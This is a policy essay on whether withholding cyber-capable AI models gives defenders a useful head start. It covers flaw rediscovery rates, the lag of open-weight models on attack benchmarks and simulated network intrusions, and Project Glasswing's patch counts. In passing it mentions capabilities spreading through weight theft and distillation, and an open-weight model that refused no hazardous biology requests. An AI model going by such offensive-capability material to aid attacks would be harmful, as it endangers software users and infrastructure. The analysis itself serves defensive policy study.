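Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a decline that was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Based on a model from reliability engineering, people had found an estimated 67.6 percent of the original flaws, which would leave about a third even in this carefully maintained system. The median older flaw survived for at least 2.6 years. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had made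 an earlier estimate for OpenBSD, but Ozment later added a note that the flaws ran out more slowly than he had first calculated.

Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports also fall when researchers lose interest in an old program, and they hold steady when better tools make up for a shrinking stock of flaws. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD was already in the code during Ozment and Schechter's study, but nobody reported it. That fits their estimate that a third of the old flaws remained, and it shows that a flaw can survive for decades in code that people inspect regularly.

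A later study, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, covers OpenBSD up to 2020 and adds Firefox. Shi, Zou and colleagues collected 263 flaws in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox and concluded that both programs had become more secure with age. Their measure of the flaws remaining in a version counts only those found later, which makes recent versions look safer than they are, since people have had less time to examine them. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code, so the inflow of new flaws in the model has not clearly slowed.

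The evidence from AI bug-finding is more recent and harder to interpret. Firefox 148 fixed 22 security flaws that Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 had helped Mozilla find. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Security.NL's Dutch news report *Mozilla dichtte mede dankzij AI vorige maand ruim vierhonderd Firefox-lekken*.

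Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) announced that defenders finally had a chance to win decisively. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as saying that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Holley also argues that attackers used to spend months of expert work on finding one flaw, while defenders had to find every flaw that an attacker might. If searching takes little work, defenders can look everywhere. He told Wired, in a passage repeated in Jacobs's *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*, that automated techniques now cover the full space of flaws, as far as Mozilla can tell.

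If attackers and defenders use similar models, that is a reason to raise Rescorla's estimate of p, the probability that someone else will find the same flaw. Two people searching a large program by hand will often find different flaws, but attackers who run a model like the defenders' on the same code will probably find many of the same ones. Repairing a flaw that defenders find with the model is therefore worth much more than a repair was in 2005, because attackers would probably have found that flaw too.

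The claim that defenders can find all the flaws is less secure. In November 2026, months after Mozilla's big round of repairs, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported results from a second company's model. If some of those 81 flaws were already in the code in April, Mythos Preview missed them. If programmers added them later, new flaws appear often enough to need constant attention. The count of 81 is well below 271, as one would expect if the number of flaws these models can find is shrinking. The comparison is rough, though, because the two models may have searched different parts of the code with different effort.

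Totals of published flaws are an even poorer guide. Braun and Kerschbaumer caution that they do not reliably measure security, because software makers don't have to publish the flaws they find themselves. Mozilla used to group some internally found flaws under one entry in the public catalogue and now lists each one separately, so its published total can rise with no change in the code.

The Chinese-language report *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) says that security repairs take up 27 percent of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10 percent a year earlier, and that Google fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June. Firefox's head, Ajit Varma, thinks AI is advancing at just the right speed for his team to repair flaws before criminals use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that the surge in discovered flaws could cause more outages if companies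 handle it badly. Jacobs, citing Wired, reports Holley as saying that some large technology companies expect to move thousands of engineers onto such work for months, while many open-source maintainers have neither the tools nor the people. Mozilla can probably repair flaws faster during a delay than most organisations can.

### When more effort helps attackers first

Even if flaws are finite, more searching does not help defenders at every stage. In 2019, AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described simple models of ground invasions and attacks on software. In these models, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker when both invest little and the defender when both invest a lot, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

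A toy example shows why this could happen with software. A program has ten flaws, and each side has a chance p of finding any given flaw, independently of the other. Defenders repair every flaw they find, and attackers get in if they find at least one that defenders missed. For a single flaw the chance of this is p(1 − p), so for the whole program it is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10

When p is 1 percent, attackers rarely find anything, and the chance of a break-in is 9.5 percent. When p is 50 percent, attackers find about five flaws, defenders have missed about half of those, and the chance rises to 94 percent. When p is 99 percent, defenders have repaired nearly everything, and the chance falls back to 9.5 percent.

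An AI model that makes searching much easier moves both sides along this curve. Releasing it to everyone at once might take both from 1 percent to 50 percent, into the most dangerous part of the curve. With a head start, defenders could reach 90 percent before attackers reach 50 percent, which would lower the chance of a break-in from 94 percent to 40 percent. If defenders reached 99 percent first, the chance would fall to about 5 percent.

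This example also explains how Mozilla can be optimistic while Anthropic worries about the coming months. Mozilla expects to reach the far end of the curve, and Anthropic is concerned about the middle. But the example assumes that every flaw defenders find gets fixed on users' systems. If users install only a fifth of the fixes during the head start, defenders have at most a 20 percent chance of closing each flaw, however good their model is. The benefit of a head start therefore also depends on how well people maintain their systems.

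### Preparing for attacks that get through

Patching is only one way to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a causal chain and use "adaptation" to mean the measures society can take after a capability has spread. They sort these measures by where they interrupt the chain. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more expensive to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when an attempt does succeed.

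One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure such as a power grid. Governments can prevent some attacks by agreeing with other countries to trace and prosecute the attackers. Grid operators can defend themselves by using AI to find and patch flaws and by sharing information about intrusions. If an attack succeeds, hospitals with backup power can keep treating patients, and cities that have practised restarting the grid can restore electricity sooner.

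Remedies are especially useful when nobody knows how many flaws are left, because a backup generator works whichever flaw the attackers used. Some remedies are quick, such as a restart drill that a city can run within weeks, while others, such as an agreement on prosecution, may take years to negotiate. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages because this gives society more time for such measures. They also warn that people can know about a danger for a long time without acting, just as measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood.

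### Software patches and vaccines

Biological defences take much longer to put in place than software fixes. A browser maker can write a fix and send it to most of its users within weeks. To protect people against a new disease, doctors have to notice it, scientists have to identify the pathogen, design a vaccine and test it in volunteers, factories have to produce the vaccine, and clinics have to give it to people.

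Covid-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, but they still took far longer than a software patch. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and researchers designed the first vaccines within days. Britain authorised one in December, almost eleven months later. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Testing, production and distribution took up most of the time, so an AI model that designs vaccines faster would shorten a stage that was already short. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants vaccines to be ready within 100 days of identifying a pathogen. Even at that speed, the first doses would arrive only near the end of a four-month window.

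If a company withholds a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody yet knows which pathogen to prepare for, so scientists can't develop a vaccine. Preparations during the delay have to be general, such as stockpiling masks, improving ventilation, monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Many of these measures don't reduce risk in proportion to the work done. A software maker can reduce its flaws one at a time, but if half of DNA suppliers screen their orders, a determined buyer can go to the other half. A monitoring network detects nothing until its laboratories are in place.

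The stock model can allow for this by adding a start-up time L, in months, before the first protection arrives. The share of the danger that defenders remove in a window of W months is then

1 − 2^(−(W − L)/h) if W is longer than L, and zero otherwise.

If a defence takes one month to start working and then halves the remaining risk every month, a four-month delay in access removes 88 percent of the risk. If the defence takes eleven months to start working, as the first Covid vaccine did, the same delay removes none of it, however quickly clinics could give the doses afterwards.

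A delay lowers total risk through better defences only where defenders have a programme that can finish all or most of its work before attackers get the capability, so it matters how far along the programme already is. Suppose a law that makes every DNA supplier screen its orders takes three years to draft, pass and enforce. A four-month delay that begins with the first draft would end with no screening in force. If legislators had started 32 months before the delay, screening would be in force when the capability is released.

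## How long the head start lasts

To finish in time, a defence programme must fit between the day people learn that a capability is coming and the day attackers can use it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period the adaptation buffer. She starts it when researchers can clearly forecast the capability, which is earlier than the first demonstration, where most people would start it. It ends when the capability is widely available. When OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

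### What restriction can buy

Toner was arguing against Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. She agrees with them about the danger, including that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people, but disagrees about what a restriction can achieve.

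Some policies target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time. Training these takes enormous computing clusters, which a government can find and count. But a terrorist needs only a model good enough to, say, help a novice hack a power grid, and the cost of reaching that fixed level of capability keeps falling. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

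Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors would only have to watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. She therefore thinks that restriction can only buy time, and that governments should plan to use that time, for example by helping operators of power grids and water systems rework their security, or by stockpiling protective equipment.

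She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping their newest models closed for a while, and better forecasting can move its start earlier. Suppose a capability usually reaches open-weight models five months after its first demonstration. If tests show that it is coming seven months before the demonstration, defenders have twelve months to prepare without anyone restricting access.

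Toner doesn't claim this will be enough. Rapid progress could bring several new threats at once, and a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that much stronger restriction is feasible. States failed to control encryption software because it was too easy to copy, but AI depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and the goodwill of governments. A government that controlled the most advanced AI could also use it to monitor chips, spot developers who were catching up and widen its own lead. This would interrupt the fall in cost that Toner's argument relies on. Leicht expects this to happen but does not want it to, and says he would tolerate a good deal more misuse if more people could share in the benefits of AI. He reports that in 2026 the US government stopped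 Anthropic from widening access to Mythos Preview, asked OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for a while, and used export controls to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market.

These cases show that Washington can delay American companies, but not that it can stop anyone else, and Leicht himself notes that the leading open-weight models are Chinese. He and Toner agree that the barriers companies build themselves, against jailbreaks or theft for example, work only for a time. They disagree about whether a state could keep costs from falling for everyone else, something no government has tried. The two camps may be closer in practice than they sound, since Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt.

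### Why the buffer ends

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the falling cost with a simple function. If a developer spends i dollars on computing power to train a model in year t, the model's performance is

p = f_t(i)

Better chips and algorithms raise f from year to year. Reaching a given performance p then costs less, so more developers can do it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given sum i also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and this moves the biggest spenders further ahead.

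The price of a chip's computing power has halved about every two years, and better algorithms for recognising images halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost of reaching a given accuracy about every six and a half months, which reduces it roughly 160-fold in four years. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell by a similar factor, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

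If the cost halves every h months, a developer with a budget B can match a model that originally cost C after

h · log₂(C/B) months

OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At the rate for image classifiers, a company with $10 million could match such a model after about 22 months, and a group with $1 million after a little over three and a half years. Language models may follow a different rate.

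The performance effect also operates during those 22 months. The leader's $100 million now buys ten times as much effective computation as before, and because large developers have been doubling their spending every two years, the actual increase is closer to twentyfold. But this lead does not stop the smaller company or its customers from misusing the model they have. It reduces the danger only if somebody uses the better model for defence. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a stronger model could find flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker ones. They are more doubtful about biology, where even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

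Biology may also be an exception to the rule that the largest companies develop new capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. A small laboratory could build a dangerous specialised tool with that much computation before any large company had demonstrated the same capability, and defenders would have no warning.

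If rivals could catch up only by waiting for costs to fall, defenders would have a fairly long head start, but capabilities also spread in faster ways. Researchers change employers and take ideas with them, and two companies often discover the same improvement independently. Foreign intelligence services or other thieves may steal a model's weights, or the developer may publish them, which nobody can undo. A rival can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation requires access to those answers, so withholding a model slows imitators, but it doesn't slow rivals who are working out the same methods themselves.

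### How far behind the open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as the best open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. Edwards and Emberson (2026) did this for the research institute Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, using Epoch AI's general index, which combines results from many tests of AI ability. They found that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

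Attackers care about narrower skills. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a technically minded novice and others meant for experts. It also tested them on simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

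The best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of seven months. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the lag had become shorter. AISI trusts the network result less because it rests on fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lags may be slightly shorter.

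AISI warned against using these figures to predict when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had both made unusually large jumps in April. A simple extrapolation, adding four to seven months to April, would give a date between August and November 2026.

In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that it was still significantly below the latest closed models. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and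 Kimi K3 in none, so an average score can hide differences in the ability that matters most to an attacker. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for the gap. That would make sense if imitators learn from the public versions of American models, which run with safeguards that the evaluators had switched off.

Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. TechInformed reported that, starting from inside the network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Whether three months is the right description of the lag depends on how often an attack has to work, because a criminal who can try a hundred companies may be satisfied with one success in ten.

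Open-weight models came closer to the leaders in tests from the autumn, though none of the tests settles whether one has caught up with Mythos Preview. In November, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on a WIRED article, the testing company Vals had models try to break into two simulated company networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI gives only to approved partners, achieved about 81 percent of the goals, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder network, where the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* concludes that restricting access to closed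 models may work less well than their developers expected.

Two Chinese open-weight models showed no lag in a test by the Israeli security company A Security, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. They matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI at confirming flaws that the company had planted in web applications. The test included no Anthropic models, and a single company ran all of it with its own software. Finding planted flaws is also easier than attacking a defended network.

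Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines cyber tests into one index for Epoch AI. On this index, GLM-5.3, the successor of GLM-5.2, matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. This is the best single figure for the autumn, and it gives no sign that the lag kept shrinking after July. The head start may already be over for particular tasks. For example, Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox patches into working attacks before Mozilla delivers the patches to users.

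The end of a buffer might bring a wave of software flaw disclosures, but such a wave is weak evidence about when the buffer ended, because it doesn't show whether attackers were using open-weight models. In the last weeks of October 2026, many critical flaws in widely used software became public, and people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, but he also thinks that much of the activity is defenders bringing in more people to patch the internet.

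Closed models have also improved, as the performance effect predicts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. The buffer for The Last Ones may be nearly over, but a new one has begun for Zero Energy.

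None of these figures applies to biological weapons, and AISI says its cyber results allow no inference about other capabilities. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was also only a few months behind closed models on biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the hazardous biology requests in the test. This was one evaluation of one model, and answering biology questions takes less than producing a pathogen does.

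### Waiting alone and waiting together

The open-weight lag measures how long attackers must wait for a model that nobody can control, but another company may release an equally capable closed model much sooner. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, and GPT-5.5 showed a similar jump the same month. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on AISI's expert tasks of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is closed, so its release gave attackers less than published weights would have, but it meant that Anthropic no longer decided alone how long they would wait.

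Suppose a developer could release a capability today but holds it back for D months, and the first rival willing to release it will have it in a months. Attackers then wait

min(D, a) months

If the rival is two months behind, a = 2, and a delay gains two months whether it lasts six months or two years. In the earlier example, a six-month delay lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.09, or 0.015 a month, if defenders used the time. A developer who waits alone lowers it by only 0.03. Defenders who need six months to close half of their flaws would close only about a fifth in two months.

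If the two companies agree to wait six months, and a third developer outside the agreement is five months behind, attackers wait five months and the reduction is 0.075. If the third developer joins and the next one is a year behind, attackers wait the full six months and the reduction is 0.09. The benefit of an agreement depends on how soon the first developer outside it catches up. Bringing in a company that is a year behind adds nothing to a six-month delay if one that is two months behind refuses to join.

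This also limits what the US government can achieve by delaying American companies. As long as Chinese developers keep publishing weights, a rule for American companies can delay a cyber capability only by about the open-weight lag, which was four to seven months in the 2026 measurements. A longer delay would require China's agreement or chip controls strict enough to slow its developers.

Developers rarely know how far behind their rivals are, and relying on an average estimate can overstate the benefit of a delay. If a rival is equally likely to be one month or seven months behind, the average is four months, but a six-month delay gains either one month or six, which averages 3.5. Having several rivals matters more. Suppose three rivals are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twelve months, independently of one another. Each would take six months on average, but the first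 arrival would come after an average of three months.

A developer who waits alone can gain more than this if its rivals depend on copying it. Suppose an open-weight developer needs four months to match the leader's capability if it has access to the leader's answers, and eight months if it works alone. If the leader releases immediately, the open-weight version appears after four months. If the leader waits six months, copying would take until the tenth month, so the open-weight developer finishes sooner by working alone, in the eighth. The delay postpones the open-weight version, which nobody can recall once it is released, by four months, even though no other developer agreed to wait.

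## Project Glasswing, a head start measured in 2026

A head start lowers total risk only if defenders use it, and outsiders can check part of what defenders did with the one Project Glasswing gave them. Anthropic publishes running counts of the flaws its models have found in open-source software and of how many the maintainers have patched. In November 2026 a critic reviewed the same records and arrived at a far lower figure.

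### From April to November

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview and had no plans to release it to the public. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It described the project as a step towards giving defenders "a durable advantage". In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gave a more modest description, saying the project had provided a "window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

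On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. It also planned to shift its support from finding flaws to getting them fixed.

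The same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model of this class available to the general public, but blocked it from cyber work that could help attackers as well as defenders. A US directive then forced the company to disable Fable 5 worldwide, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5, the version with full cyber abilities, for a small group of organisations.

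In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model their own instructions, which makes it harder to misuse. In October the company moved Glasswing's members into its wider programme for vetted security professionals and opened a free scanner to open-source projects.

### The first six weeks

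By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them serious (high or critical severity). Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the serious candidates. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 of those were serious. From these rates, Anthropic estimated that the model had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code.

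By then, maintainers had patched 75 serious flaws, 14 percent of the 530 or so they had been told about and about 2 percent of those Anthropic believed the model had found. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws.

Anthropic had sent 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity to 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws, according to totals Coopersmith (2026) shared with an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* adds that maintainers had acknowledged 1,451 of the reports. They had therefore acknowledged about nine reports in ten but patched only about one flaw in sixteen, so most of the delay came after they had read the report.

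Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90-day disclosure period. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some repairs. Maintainers were also overloaded, and even Anthropic's fairly slow reporting was adding to their work. If the main cause had been that the reports were new, the backlog should have shrunk by the autumn.

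### The count in November

The backlog had grown by 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) updated its public dashboard. Mythos Preview and other Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had sent 680 projects 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without an outside check, and maintainers had patched 629 flaws.

The share of reported flaws with a patch had risen from 6 percent in May to 12 percent, so Anthropic was right that many patches were still to come. But reports were arriving at about 650 a month and patches at about 100, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

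Maintainers make about 100 patches a month against an average queue of 3,000 reports. That is a repair rate of 3.3 percent a month, or a repair half-life of roughly 21 months. At that rate, they would fix 18 percent of the reported flaws during a six-month head start. The real half-life is probably shorter, because some unchecked reports describe no real flaw and some patches go uncounted.

The two-week average that Anthropic gave in May is compatible with this if it covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, because no slow repairs would have been finished in a programme a few weeks old.

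### VulnCheck's 217 and Anthropic's 629

A week after the update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings and called this a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing*, an article for the German site KIberblick, that the company ended its post with advertising for its own products. He checked the individual figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found them correct, but disagreed with VulnCheck's interpretation.

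The 217 fixes are the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of the flaws that the company has reported or plans to report. The 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, including the 217. Neither figure measures how many users have installed the patches.

VulnCheck also wrote that only 15 fixes had been added since September, which is true of the ledger. But its researcher Patrick Garrity had recorded both totals at the time in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 patches on the dashboard. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 flaws over the next two months.

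The usual 45 days of secrecy after a patch could make the ledger lag a little, but they don't explain the whole gap. By November the 45 days had passed for all 421 patches from September, and the ledger still showed only 217. Garrity's complaint that Anthropic's records disagree with each other is therefore fair. But the ledger probably makes the repairs look slower than they were, and Garrity's own list has 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number he counts as fixed.

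The denominators differ as well. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the 37,966 candidates as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. The 5,087 are the flaws that maintainers have actually heard about. Depending on which figures one divides, the share of flaws fixed varies by a factor of more than twenty:

| Fixes counted | Divided by | Share fixed |
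|---|---|---|
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 629 patched by maintainers | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 217 marked as fixed in the ledger | 5,087 reported flaws | 4.3% |
| 629 patched by maintainers | 5,087 reported flaws | 12.4% |

Maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so 12.4 percent is the fairest measure of their work. VulnCheck's larger denominator is more relevant to the head start, because an attacker with a similar model could find the unreported flaws too. Nobody knows how many of the 37,966 candidates are real. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of those they checked, but they checked only 17 percent of the total, and that sample may not represent the rest because Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws. The 94.2 percent also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to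 fix.

A duplicate in Anthropic's ledger is a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so VulnCheck was wrong to take the rise in duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates in November, compared with two in September. Anthropic identified many of these before the November update and stopped counting them, which is why some of its totals were lower than in October.

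Garrity's underlying worry is still reasonable. In September he found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Some of the 419 entries that Anthropic has withdrawn also repeated known flaws. In November the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, said that other researchers had independently found several flaws that AI tools had already identified. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team will release fixes more often as a result. These overlaps suggest that Rescorla's p, the chance of rediscovery, is high, which would make each month that a known flaw spends in a queue more dangerous. In June VulnCheck asked how many flaws in Anthropic's backlog attackers would find and use first, and nobody has published an answer.

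### Where repairs were fast and where they were slow

Repairs were fastest where the organisation that found the flaws also controlled the code. Mozilla's 271 repairs, for example, all went into a single Firefox release. Mozilla also had a head start. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes work with Mozilla that began before Glasswing. The older model Opus 4.6 had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

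Other companies also patched their own code quickly. Opus 4.7 helped them fix over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product for businesses. Anthropic attributes the speed to the companies not having to wait for volunteers. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so these repairs did not depend on access to the withheld model.

Hackaday reports that Microsoft, one of the launch partners, fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in its November update and more than 5,100 over the year. The average in 2025 was around 100 a month. The increase is credited to AI tools, but the totals do not show how much of it came from Mythos Preview.

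Open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, have had mixed experiences. The best-known example is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. In May, Mythos Preview flagged five supposedly confirmed flaws in curl. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg and his colleagues examined them for hours and were left with one low-severity flaw.

Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 for which figures are available, 19 described no vulnerability, six described low-severity flaws, and nine still awaited a verdict. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public posts, because it was receiving an "avalanche" of them from all sources. A false report takes up time that a volunteer could have used to repair a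 real flaw.

Curl may be an unusually hard case, since many people and tools had already searched its code. Reports on other projects were better. Professional testers examined 97 serious findings in 48 projects from an early version of the OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) gives Anthropic's summary of the results, in which 85 findings met its standard for reporting, 11 were real but repeated known flaws or other findings, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, which makes encryption software, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

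Claude's severity ratings are less reliable. Garrity found that, among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent serious while the maintainers called 51.3 percent serious. A maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings would treat many minor flaws as urgent.

Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes Anthropic as saying that the OSS Scanner sends its reports to maintainers "without human review or triage". This shifts the slow step, checking, from Anthropic to the maintainers. As of October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and manually reviewed about 6,000. To limit the extra burden, Anthropic scans only projects that ask for it, and unchecked reports carry no 90-day deadline. It also recommends the service to teams that already keep up with verified reports, so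 the projects with the longest queues are the least suited to it.

Part of the slowness is deliberate. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. Careful checking beforehand may help more than a slower pace. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that verifies each finding and sends a reproducible proof with it, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 reports. It averaged eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's seven and a half. He has an interest in the result, and the projects may have been less busy than those Anthropic reports to.

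A patch also has to reach the versions that companies are running. IBM and Red Hat started Lightwell in June, with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, to address this. Since then it has repaired over 400 previously unknown flaws in basic Java libraries, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A customer can submit a flaw in an old version it still uses. Red Hat writes a fix for that version, agrees on it with the project's maintainers and delivers a finished replacement. This spares the customer a risky upgrade, but the service is only for selected corporate customers.

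Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, has tried another shortcut by letting paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This shortens the wait but increases the chance that a faulty patch breaks something.

### Whether the withheld model was special

If Mythos Preview was no better than models that anyone could use, withholding it delayed attackers very little. Bruce Schneier (2026), who had welcomed Mozilla's repairs, denied in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and he called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He also thought there was "something fishy" about the data, since maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and Anthropic would not release the details. One reader replied that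 without those details Schneier could not be sure that Mythos was no better.

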